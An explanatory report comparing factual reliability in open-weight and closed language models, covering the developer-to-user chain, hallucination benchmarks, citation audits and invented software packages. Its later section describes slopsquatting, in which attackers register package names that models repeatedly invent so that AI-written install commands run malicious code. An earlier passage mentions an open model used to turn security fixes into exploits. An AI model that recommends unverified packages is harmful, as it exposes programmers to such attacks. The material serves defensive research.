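# Factual reliability of open and closed AI models, and who is responsible for errors in deployment

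## What are open and closed models, and who handles a model before it reaches a user?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including program code, by calculating with a very large set of numbers called weights. The organisation that trains the model, its developer, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against a huge body of text. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model, run it and change it. These are called open-weight models, or open models for short, and well-known families include DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send text to the model and receive its answers. These are closed models, and they include Anthropic's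 Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models.

Both kinds of model produce falsehoods. A model may give a wrong date, or write code that calls a function that doesn't exist, and present the result as fact. This is usually called hallucination. If open models hallucinate more than closed ones, that matters to a developer deciding whether to publish weights and to a company choosing a model to build on, and it may matter to a court deciding who pays for the damage. Coding assistants are a useful case because they commonly use open models and their false outputs can end up in running programs.

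### Open weights are not open source

People often call open models "open source", a term from software, but most are not. Young (2026) recounts in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* that the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s wanted anyone to be able to run, study, modify and pass on a program, which requires its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. Nobody writes a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and when the model gives a wrong date, there is no line that a reader could find and correct.

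*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release a model's weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, all the training data they can legally share, and a detailed description of the rest. It was published by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open source software. When volunteers tested the AI definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked some of the components or had licence terms that restrict use. The Open Source Initiative notes that without the training code, outsiders cannot repeat a model's development to find out where a bias came in. Similarly, a company that downloads a model's weights can measure how often it makes factual errors but usually cannot trace why.

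Access to a model's weights allows further training. Fine-tuning means training an existing model, the base model, on additional data for some purpose; the result is called a fine-tune. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) points out that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but they keep the new weights.

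### One coding assistant, from developer to bystander

In March 2026 Cursor, the maker of a code editor, launched a model called Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared several base models on its own tests and picked Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion weights. Cursor trained it further on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and the training strengthened whatever had led to good solutions. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, ran the model during that stage. The launch post did not mention Kimi. Cursor confirmed the connection after users had spotted it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor built Composer 2 from an open model but offers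 it as a closed one, selling it by the token (a fragment of text) and classing it with "other proprietary models".

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.5, knows what data went into the model. Before release, it could test the model for as long as it liked and could decide not to release it. Afterwards it can publish a better version, but it cannot change or recall the copies on other people's machines, or see how people use them unless they tell it. The developer of a closed model also knows how its model was trained and controls testing and release, but it keeps control after release too. Every request passes through its service, so it can watch for problems and correct or retire the model for all customers at once. It can see the code that the model wrote in its request logs, but not whether a hospital went on to run it.

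The fine-tuner (here Cursor) sees the base model's weights and its own data, but seldom the developer's data. It can change the weights freely, compare the result with the base model, and drop the project if the result is bad. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, the scores were 65.1 and 73.7 in Cursor's own set-up, but Kimi's developer reported a score of 73.0, which would leave almost no gain. These tests count completed coding tasks rather than false statements, so they don't show whether Composer 2 invents things more or less often than Kimi does. With a closed base model, the fine-tuner can train only in the ways the developer's service permits, and it loses its fine-tuned model if the developer withdraws the service.

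A host runs a model on its own servers and sells access. For an open model, the host chooses the hardware, software and numerical precision, any of which can alter the output a little. The host can test its copy against the developer's published results, monitor traffic and cut off a customer, though that customer can then go to another host. A closed model normally has no independent host. The developer runs it, or a cloud company does so under contract, so a customer whom the developer cuts off cannot get the same model elsewhere.

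Cursor is also an integrator, the company that builds the model into a product. An integrator writes the standing instructions sent to the model with each request and decides which tools the model can use. It can also add checks between the output and the user, or switch the feature off. If the model is open, the integrator can keep one version for years, run any test on it, and inspect its internal calculations. If the model is closed, the integrator can test it only by sending requests and reading the answers, and the version it tested may not be available the next year. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* adds that integrators know what they changed in a model but usually cannot see directly how it was originally developed or how it is later used. BSA is a trade association of software companies, and its conclusion that duties should fit each company's role suits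 its members, but its account of what each company can see agrees with that of Srikumar and colleagues.

The programmer sees the code, can run and test it, and can rewrite it or throw it away. The programmer is probably the last person to look at the output itself, and may do so late, because Composer 2 can edit files and run commands as well as suggest text. Whether the underlying model is open makes little difference to the programmer, unless they download an open model and run it at home. In that case they also become the host and integrator, with the powers and work of both roles.

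The finished software also affects other people, such as the customers of a bank whose payment system contains the code. They can complain or switch banks, but they cannot see or test the model and usually do not know that one was involved. Srikumar and colleagues place such people outside the value chain, with medical patients as their example.

Publishing weights thus spreads control across several companies, whereas a closed developer can hold most of it alone. According to Srikumar and colleagues, when one company fills several roles, it is easier to say who is accountable, but outsiders have less to inspect. In a long chain of companies, it's possible that none takes responsibility. Moonshot, for example, may assume that Cursor tests for false statements, while Cursor assumes that Moonshot already has. Laws use their own terms for some of these roles, such as "provider" and "manufacturer".

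### Knowing, abstaining and keeping to the documents

Factual reliability covers three abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. The first is recalling facts learned in training. For example, one question from a test of software knowledge is which type of error JavaScript raises when a program applies the delete operator to super.prop. The second is abstention, which means declining to answer instead of making something up when the model has not learned the fact. The third is keeping to a supplied text, such as the JavaScript documentation, when a programmer includes it with the question.

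The question comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, who put 6,000 such questions to 36 models. The models had no documents or search tools, and their instructions were to answer only when confident. Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. Then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

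Accuracy measures what the model knows. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right.

A hallucination rate means little without its denominator, which varies between studies. *KGHaluBench* (2026) sorts answers into correct descriptions, hallucinations and abstentions, and reports each as a share of all questions. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both got 38.80% right, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of the questions and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama declined to answer about 31% and Gemma under 3%. Jackson and colleagues divide hallucinations by the number of questions the model failed to get right, which would give 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma.

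Abstaining too often is also a problem, because a model that declines half of what people ask is not much use, however honest it is. In the same benchmark, the open model gpt-oss-20b declined 55.93% of the questions, and the closed Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40%. The problem also affects Jackson and colleagues' overall index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. By that measure, a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth of the 36.

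Answers that are not supported by the supplied documents need a separate test. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) follows earlier work in calling these faithfulness errors, as opposed to factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests for faithfulness errors by asking the same question twice, once with a text that contains the answer and once with a text that does not. Models tended to answer in both cases, which the study links to their use of knowledge from training. For a coding assistant, the documents are the project's own files and the manuals of the libraries it uses. An assistant given the manual for an old version of a library might still write a call that exists only in the new version, and that call will fail if the project uses the old one.

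All these kinds of scores are somewhat noisy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cautions that a grading program that looks for an exact match will mark a right answer wrong if that wording isn't on its list of accepted answers.

### Error and misuse

Most of the public argument about open weights is about people who deliberately use a model to do harm, rather than about factual reliability. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warned in July 2026 that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a lasting and irreversible risk of misuse. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an example from October 2026 in its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*. Its researchers used the open model GLM 5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet shipped to users into working attacks, at roughly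 $1,000 each.

Those attacks were dangerous because the model's output was correct, whereas the programmer was harmed because the model's code was wrong. A more capable model is therefore more dangerous in an attacker's hands, but it may well be better for the programmer. An attacker also wants to remove safeguards, and having the weights makes that possible. By contrast, hardly anyone wants to train a model out of admitting ignorance, though a careless fine-tuner might do it by accident. Srikumar and colleagues call this kind of carelessness "reckless use" and distinguish it from intentional misuse. Shipping an assistant without testing it is also reckless use, and the resulting failures are errors. Withholding weights to prevent errors would therefore need its own evidence, separate from the case based on misuse.

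### The capability lag

Epoch AI estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the older leader. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

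By late October 2026 Epoch AI had published no newer general figure, only narrower estimates of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly. The four-month figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, possibly because their developers train harder towards the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Hosting may explain part of that difference, since testers who want to protect private questions often send them to outside hosts, some of which run the models badly.

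The top closed model also led the top open one on Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. Its lead was 49 rating points in March 2026, up from 7 in August 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 49-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes between the two.

None of these figures measures how often a model states a falsehood. Many benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. This rewards guessing, so a developer can raise its model's score while making the model less likely to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Jackson and colleagues compared their results with a general index of capability and found that the index did not reliably predict either knowledge or a low hallucination rate. Some open models did much better or much worse than their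 general capability suggested. How readily a model abstains depends largely on what its developer rewarded in training, and a developer four months behind can reward abstention as easily as the leading developer. Factual knowledge probably depends more on model size and training effort, so some of the lag may carry over to it.

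## Are open models less reliable about facts than closed ones?

The leading closed models have more factual knowledge than the leading open ones, and in 2026 the gap was still wide. Both groups include models that decline to respond when they lack the answer and models that guess. Researchers who directly compared the two groups found anything from no difference to a large one, mostly because they picked models of very different sizes.

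### How AA-Omniscience works

The most useful figures come from AA-Omniscience, the test that includes the JavaScript question. Jackson and colleagues built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program built around a language model writes the questions from authoritative sources, such as a programming language's official documentation, and rewrites or discards ambiguous ones. It also discards questions that current models answer too easily, so models are wrong more often on the test than they would be in everyday use.

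Every question has one short answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain as an abstention. Another language model grades the replies.

Besides accuracy and the hallucination rate, the benchmark has a main score, the index. With c, p, i and a again standing for correct, partly correct and incorrect answers and abstentions,

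index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers. Suppose a programmer asks two models 1,000 questions. Model A gets 680 right and has a hallucination rate of 70%, so it gives 224 wrong answers (70% of the remaining 320). Model B gets only 300 right but has a hallucination rate of 28%, so it gives 196 wrong answers (28% of the remaining 700).

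| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 680 | 300 |
| Incorrect answers | 224 | 196 |
| Abstentions and partly correct answers | 96 | 504 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate | 70% | 28% |
| Index | 45.6 | 10.4 |
| Incorrect answers as a share of correct and incorrect ones | 25% | 40% |

Model A's hallucination rate is two and a half times model B's, but it gives the programmer only 28 more false answers. Model A even does better in the last row of the table, where about one in four of its definite answers is wrong, compared with two in five for model B. Model B's hallucination rate is low because it declines to answer about half of the questions.

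Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The index counts one wrong answer as cancelling one right one, and by that measure model A is well ahead. Model A gives 380 more right answers than model B and 28 more wrong ones, so model B is better only if a wrong answer does nearly 14 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true of a drug dose or an encryption setting, but probably not of most programming questions, where a mistake often shows up as soon as the code runs.

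### How the leading models score

When Jackson and colleagues published the benchmark in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were slightly more accurate, at 39% against 36% for Claude, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus, Grok 4 and GPT-5 are all closed models.

Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) compared the three strongest new open models with three closed ones in April 2026. For comparison, the table includes the company's Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests of general capability.

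| Model | Kind | Number of weights | Intelligence Index | AA-Omniscience index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 1 trillion | 54 | 6 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Open | 1 trillion | 54 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 1.6 trillion | 52 | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Undisclosed | 60 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | Undisclosed | 57 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | Undisclosed | 57 | 33 |

The open models were only a few points behind in general capability, but on AA-Omniscience they averaged 0, while the closed models averaged 26. The open models are very large, so small size can't be the whole explanation. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. Kimi K2.6's score of 6 is above the top score in November 2025, which was 4.8, so the best open model is at most about five months behind. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general capability at around that time was four months.

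A low index can result from limited knowledge or frequent guessing. A model with 36% right answers and 30% wrong scores 6, and so does one with 20% right and 14% wrong. Artificial Analysis notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro hallucinated considerably more than the other two open models, so guessing explains at least some of its negative score.

Scores on the original questions rose quickly. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, according to Jackson and colleagues. In October Artificial Analysis released a revised test with 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable.

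By the start of November, the top three models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were all closed: Gemini 4 Carbon with an index of 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Subtracting its index from its accuracy shows that it gave false answers to about 22% of all the questions, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%, so it closely resembles model A in the example. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its index implies an accuracy of about 59% and false answers to about 5% of the questions. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

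Both closed and open models thus vary widely in how often they guess. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original questions, at 1%. A model that small can't store many facts, so it probably declined to answer most of the questions. In the November 2025 results, the open Llama 3.1 405B had a low hallucination rate, while the open gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2 had high ones.

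*KGHaluBench* tested 25 models and reports their abstention rates, which ran from 0.6% to 55.9% among the open models and from 0.3% to 49.7% among the closed ones. OpenAI's models alone cover nearly that whole range. Of its closed models, GPT-4.1 declined to answer 0.3% of the questions and GPT-5-mini 49.7%, while its open model gpt-oss-20b declined 55.9%. This fits the idea that abstention depends on the developer's training choices rather than on openness.

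Results on knowledge favor closed models more consistently. Closed models hold the top places for accuracy in the newest version of AA-Omniscience, and the five best models in *KGHaluBench* are also closed.

Training on published questions does not seem to explain the gap. Open models often do worse on private questions than on public ones, but when Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private parts of the new test, the average difference was only 0.2 points. However, the company had only just published the public part, so developers could not yet have trained on it. The same comparison a year later would be more informative.

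### Invented references

Several researchers have tested the narrower question of whether models invent academic references. Invented references are convenient to study because, as with invented software packages, researchers can look them up in a database.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked five open and five closed models for the important papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models, which had no search tools, gave 69,557 citations. A program looked for each one in three databases of academic papers and scored the best match out of 100, mostly on the title but also on the authors and year. Naser counted a citation as real if it scored at least 80 and as hallucinated otherwise, then repeated the count with a looser threshold of 65.

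| Model | Kind | Citations | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | Closed | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | Open | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
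| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Closed | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

At the stricter threshold, 41.3% of citations from open models were hallucinated, compared with 42.3% from closed models. Naser concludes that whether a model's weights are public is almost no help in predicting how accurately it cites.

Those percentages pool all the citations in each group, so models that produce more citations count for more. The two GPT-5 models had the lowest rates but produced less than half as many citations as most of the others, so they supplied only 23% of the closed group's citations despite being two of its five models. If every model counts equally, the average rate is 41.5% for open models and 37.1% for closed ones, so closed models now look better by 4.4 points.

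A librarian with a collection of AI-written citations can use the pooled rate to estimate how many are false. The equal average is more relevant to someone choosing a model, although people don't choose models at random. A third method is to compare false citations per question, since every model received the same prompts. The average closed model produced about 2,500 hallucinated citations and the average open model about 3,300, but the closed models also produced fewer real citations, averaging about 3,400 compared with 4,700 for the open models.

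The threshold affects the comparison more than the weighting does. Naser had another model search the web for a sample of 75 citations that had scored between 65 and 79, and 71 were real papers. The stricter rates therefore count many real papers as invented because the citations got small details wrong. The closed models' four-point lead disappears at the looser threshold, where the pooled rates fall to 16.9% for open models and 18.0% for closed ones, and the equally weighted averages are 17.1% and 17.2%.

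Another weakness of the headline figures is that they probably mix recalling references from training with copying them from a list, which is a much easier task. Models hallucinated 74.1% of citations when Naser asked for recent papers and 55.0% when he asked for the most influential ones. Both figures are above the overall rate of 41.7%, so the total must include citations from some other kind of prompt. Naser also gave the models lists of candidate papers and asked them to pick five, and the total probably includes those citations.

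Hallucination rates differ far more within the open and closed groups than between them. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 16 points lower than the smaller Llama 4 Scout's, and GPT-5-mini's was 12 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's. Newer models did not always hallucinate less. OpenAI's rate fell by 34 points between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose by 8 between Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5.

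### Two studies that favour closed models

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, got a very different result from two closed models, Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, and two open ones, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B. The open models date from 2024 and have only 8 and 14 billion weights. Each model answered each of 144 research questions with a paragraph of academic prose and five references, again without search.

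In one study, a program could verify 38.1% of the references given by Claude Sonnet and 23.5% of those given by GPT-4o, both closed models, but only 9.0% for Qwen and 6.8% for Llama, which are open. On average the closed models were 22.9 percentage points ahead (95% confidence interval 19.1 to 26.6). Some of the references that the program could not verify were real. Roughly half of all references fell into an intermediate category, and when the researchers checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained uncertain.

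Zhao and colleagues then changed the prompt. When they asked for a survey of the research with eight references, Claude Sonnet improved to 47.5% while Qwen fell to 2.0%, and the closed models' average lead grew to 31.0 points. When they asked only for recent papers, every model did badly and the lead shrank to 5.7 points. Nearly all of that lead came from Claude Sonnet, since GPT-4o scored 1.9%, barely above Qwen's 1.4% and Llama's 1.1%. With all the restrictions combined, GPT-4o did slightly worse than Llama. The closed models led on average under every prompt, but their lead varied more than fivefold, and sometimes only Claude Sonnet was clearly ahead.

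*KGHaluBench* found a smaller gap. Each model writes 200-word descriptions of people or things from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each description must include three specified details, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. A model gets one point for each correct detail, or a single point if it abstains, and the benchmark then adjusts the total for the difficulty of the questions. The ten closed models had an average accuracy score of 55.94%, and the seven open models with at least 235 billion weights averaged 48.32%.

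The gap between open and closed models is much wider when smaller open models are included. The five smallest open models, with between 8 and 32 billion weights, averaged only about 24%, and all 15 open models together averaged about 38%. The largest open models averaged about 24 points more than the smallest, a difference three times as large as that between the largest open models and the closed ones. The two groups also overlap. GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion weights, scored 54.35%, ahead of the closed Claude Opus 4.1 with 52.71%.

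The large open models also misidentified the subject more often. When they attempted an answer, it failed to match the subject's description about 22% of the time, compared with 13% for the closed models. Llama 3.1 405B did much better than the other large open models, at 10.9%, about the same as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. It declined 38% of the questions, so it attempted fewer of the ones it was likely to get wrong.

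### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains much of the difference in results. Zhao and colleagues compared small open models with closed ones that are presumably far larger, and acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size and openness. Naser left out the largest closed models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, and tested cheaper "mini", "nano" and "Haiku" models instead, but his open group included Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights. His selection probably favours open models as much as Zhao and colleagues' selection favours closed ones. *KGHaluBench*, which compares large open models with a mixture of closed ones, falls in between.

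Naser warns of the opposite imbalance, since his closed group includes two strong GPT-5 models and his open group has nothing comparable. Without those two, the closed group's equally weighted average at the stricter threshold would rise from 37.1% to 50.3%, well above the open group's. With only five models on each side, adding or removing one or two can reverse the result.

Open models can be very large. In 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish them by 27 July, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*. But the models that people can run on their own computers are all open, and most of them are small. A programmer deciding between a 14-billion-weight model on a laptop and a closed coding assistant faces roughly the choice that Zhao and colleagues tested. The large gap matters to that programmer, even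 though openness did not cause it. Comparisons of large models are more relevant to an integrator that can afford to run Kimi K3.

Instructions about abstaining also affect the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last in Naser's audit at the stricter threshold. In Jackson and colleagues' November 2025 results, it had one of the lower hallucination rates, 26%, although it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues told the models that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident existed but also to list at least eight, and a model that can reliably recall only a few papers can't do both.

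Naser suggests that changes in safety training or training data might explain why Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5. The conflict in the prompt may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the decline. The GPT-5 family shows the opposite pattern. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience, but GPT-5-mini was the best model in Naser's audit, where it kept its lists short. A model can answer cautiously on one test and guess freely on another, so a ranking from one test may not carry over to a product with different standing instructions.

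Two models that know different amounts will state about equally few falsehoods if both abstain when unsure. But if a prompt demands an answer, such as a list of five references, the model that knows less will invent more. This may explain some of the gap that Zhao and colleagues measured, since they asked for a fixed number of references and the open models they tested knew very few.

None of these researchers let the models search the web. Many products do, and a coding assistant can usually open the project's files and the library's documentation. Search should reduce the advantage of a model that has memorised more, but it is hard to predict by how much. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs some knowledge to search well, such as what an acronym stands for. They also suggest that a model with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit products with search, because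 it is more likely to look something up than to guess. If so, an integrator with a good search tool should care more about whether a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer than about its accuracy, and open models are clearly behind only on accuracy.

The models' age and origin also make the comparison harder. The models in Zhao and colleagues' open group were already old when the study appeared, and scores have risen so fast that a result for a 2024 model is weak evidence about a model from late 2026. The ten most capable open models in April 2026 all came from Chinese developers, according to Artificial Analysis, while the leading closed ones are American. Comparing open and closed models therefore largely means comparing Chinese and American ones, usually on questions in English. This might put the open models at a disadvantage, although Naser found no sign of it. The two Chinese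 models in his study hallucinated 37.0% of their citations, and the seven American ones 42.1%.

### How to isolate the effect of openness

Publishing a model's weights does not change them, so it cannot by itself make the model less reliable. If Moonshot runs Kimi K3 on its own servers the day before release, and someone else runs an exact copy with the same settings the day after, the two should make mistakes equally often.

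Openness could still affect factual reliability indirectly. Developers that publish weights may have less money for training, or may care more about scores on public benchmarks than about whether the model declines to answer when unsure. After release, a host may compress the model, or someone may damage it by fine-tuning. A closed developer can also add components outside the model. For example, Jackson and colleagues list one entry as Claude Fable 5 with an "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that a second model handled some of the requests. The score then measures the whole service, so an open model tested by itself is at a disadvantage unrelated to its weights.

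These indirect effects need different experiments. Researchers could measure what happens after release using a model that its developer sells through an API before publishing the weights, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3. They would send the same questions to the developer's API before and after publication, to a downloaded copy and to several outside hosts. Any difference would have to come from how each one runs the model, or from a change the developer made to its own service.

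It is harder to measure whether developers train open models differently. Researchers would need to compare open and closed models of the same size and age, trained with similar amounts of computing power and data, but closed developers seldom publish those details. Researchers could match models by general capability instead, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a large model and a small, well-trained one can have the same general score and store very different numbers of facts.

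*KGHaluBench* tested two models from the same developer, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b and closed GPT-5-mini, which removes at least one difference from the comparison. Both had training data up to June 2024, and both abstained often, gpt-oss-120b on 39% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 50%. Accuracy was 40.6% for gpt-oss-120b and 49.6% for GPT-5-mini. When the models attempted an answer, gpt-oss-120b's answers failed to match the subject 23% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5-mini. The gap is fairly large, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5-mini's size, so size could explain all of it.

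A more convincing study would test several dozen models and record each one's size, age and developer where known. It would include two versions of every question, one that allows the model to abstain and one that requires an answer, and run both with and without search. Artificial Analysis already tests more than enough models for this. If researchers also published how many answers from each model were correct, partly correct, incorrect or declined, a bank and a hobbyist could each work out which model was more reliable for them, based on how much a false answer would harm them.

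## Do open models invent more software packages when they write code?

In 2024, open models invented packages about four times as often as closed ones. By 2026, one large open model invented them about as often as several leading closed models, while small open models still invented them much more often. Size now seems to matter more than openness, although the studies tested different models in different ways.

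### How an invented package becomes a security problem

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have written and published. Programmers download them from a registry, usually PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The command that downloads a package may also run code from it immediately. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can publish a package and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

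A coding assistant that writes a program also chooses its packages, often from memory. If it names one that doesn't exist, the install command normally fails. But if an attacker has noticed that models tend to invent that name and has published a harmful package under it, the command installs it and runs its code on the programmer's machine. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The term plays on typosquatting, an older attack that registers misspelled versions of popular names.

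The attack depends on models repeating the package names they invent, which they often do. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had led models to invent a package and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%. An attacker can find the persistent names by prompting a model as any user would, so keeping its weights secret does not protect against this.

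### The gap in 2024

Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The three closed models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The 13 open ones included versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral, and the largest had a few tens of billions of weights. The researchers ran all the open models in quantised form, with the weights rounded to save memory. About half the prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

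Identifying the packages a piece of code needs is hard because code imports modules, whose names can differ from the name of the package that contains them. For example, a program that uses the package opencv-python imports it as cv2. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected package names in three ways. They took names from any install commands in the output, asked each model which packages its code required, and asked it which packages would help with the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from lists of all packages on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024.

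The models produced 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for closed models and 21.7% for open ones. The table shows all three closed models and some of the open ones.

| Model | Kind | Invented, Python | Invented, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 5.8% | 8.7% |
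| WizardCoder 33B | Open | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | Open | 13.6% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Open | 16.6% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | Open | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Open | 26.1% | 35.7% |
| CodeLlama 13B | Open | 18.0% | 28.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | Open | 21.2% | 34.6% |

Every open model invented packages more often than every closed model in both languages. Size made no consistent difference among the 13 open models. The smallest DeepSeek Coder model had the lowest rate of the 13 in Python, and the largest CodeLlama model did worse than the mid-sized one.

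The gap is nearly as wide if only the install commands in the Python output are counted. By that measure, the closed models invented 4.1% of packages and the open ones 15.0%. This suggests that the gap doesn't come mainly from asking the models for lists, where a weak model might describe decent code badly.

Studies may also overcount inventions by including standard-library modules, which come with the programming language and so have no entry in the registry. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting these modules as inventions raised Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points, and they argue that earlier studies made this mistake. It probably didn't affect the 2024 figures much. Churilov at first checked names against Spracklen and colleagues' own lists and found no standard-library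 modules among the supposed inventions.

### The 2026 replication

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 responses. Four were closed, and the fifth was DeepSeek V3.2, an open model with 671 billion weights, about 20 times as many as the largest CodeLlama. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models for lists. The figures here come from the paper's fourth version, published in November 2026, which replaces the numbers in earlier versions.

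For that version, Churilov checked the names against the live registries on 7 and 8 November, using two methods for each registry. A name counted as missing only if both methods failed to find it in both rounds. Churilov also compared package and response dates, and counted a name as invented if someone registered the package only after the model named it. Correct imports whose module name differs from the package name did not count as inventions, at least for the thousand or so common cases in a published table.

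Churilov reports a rate per mention, which is the share of package references that were invented, and a rate per generation, which is the share of responses that contained at least one invented package. If a response names ten packages and one is invented, it counts as one invention in ten references toward the first rate and as one response with an invention toward the second.

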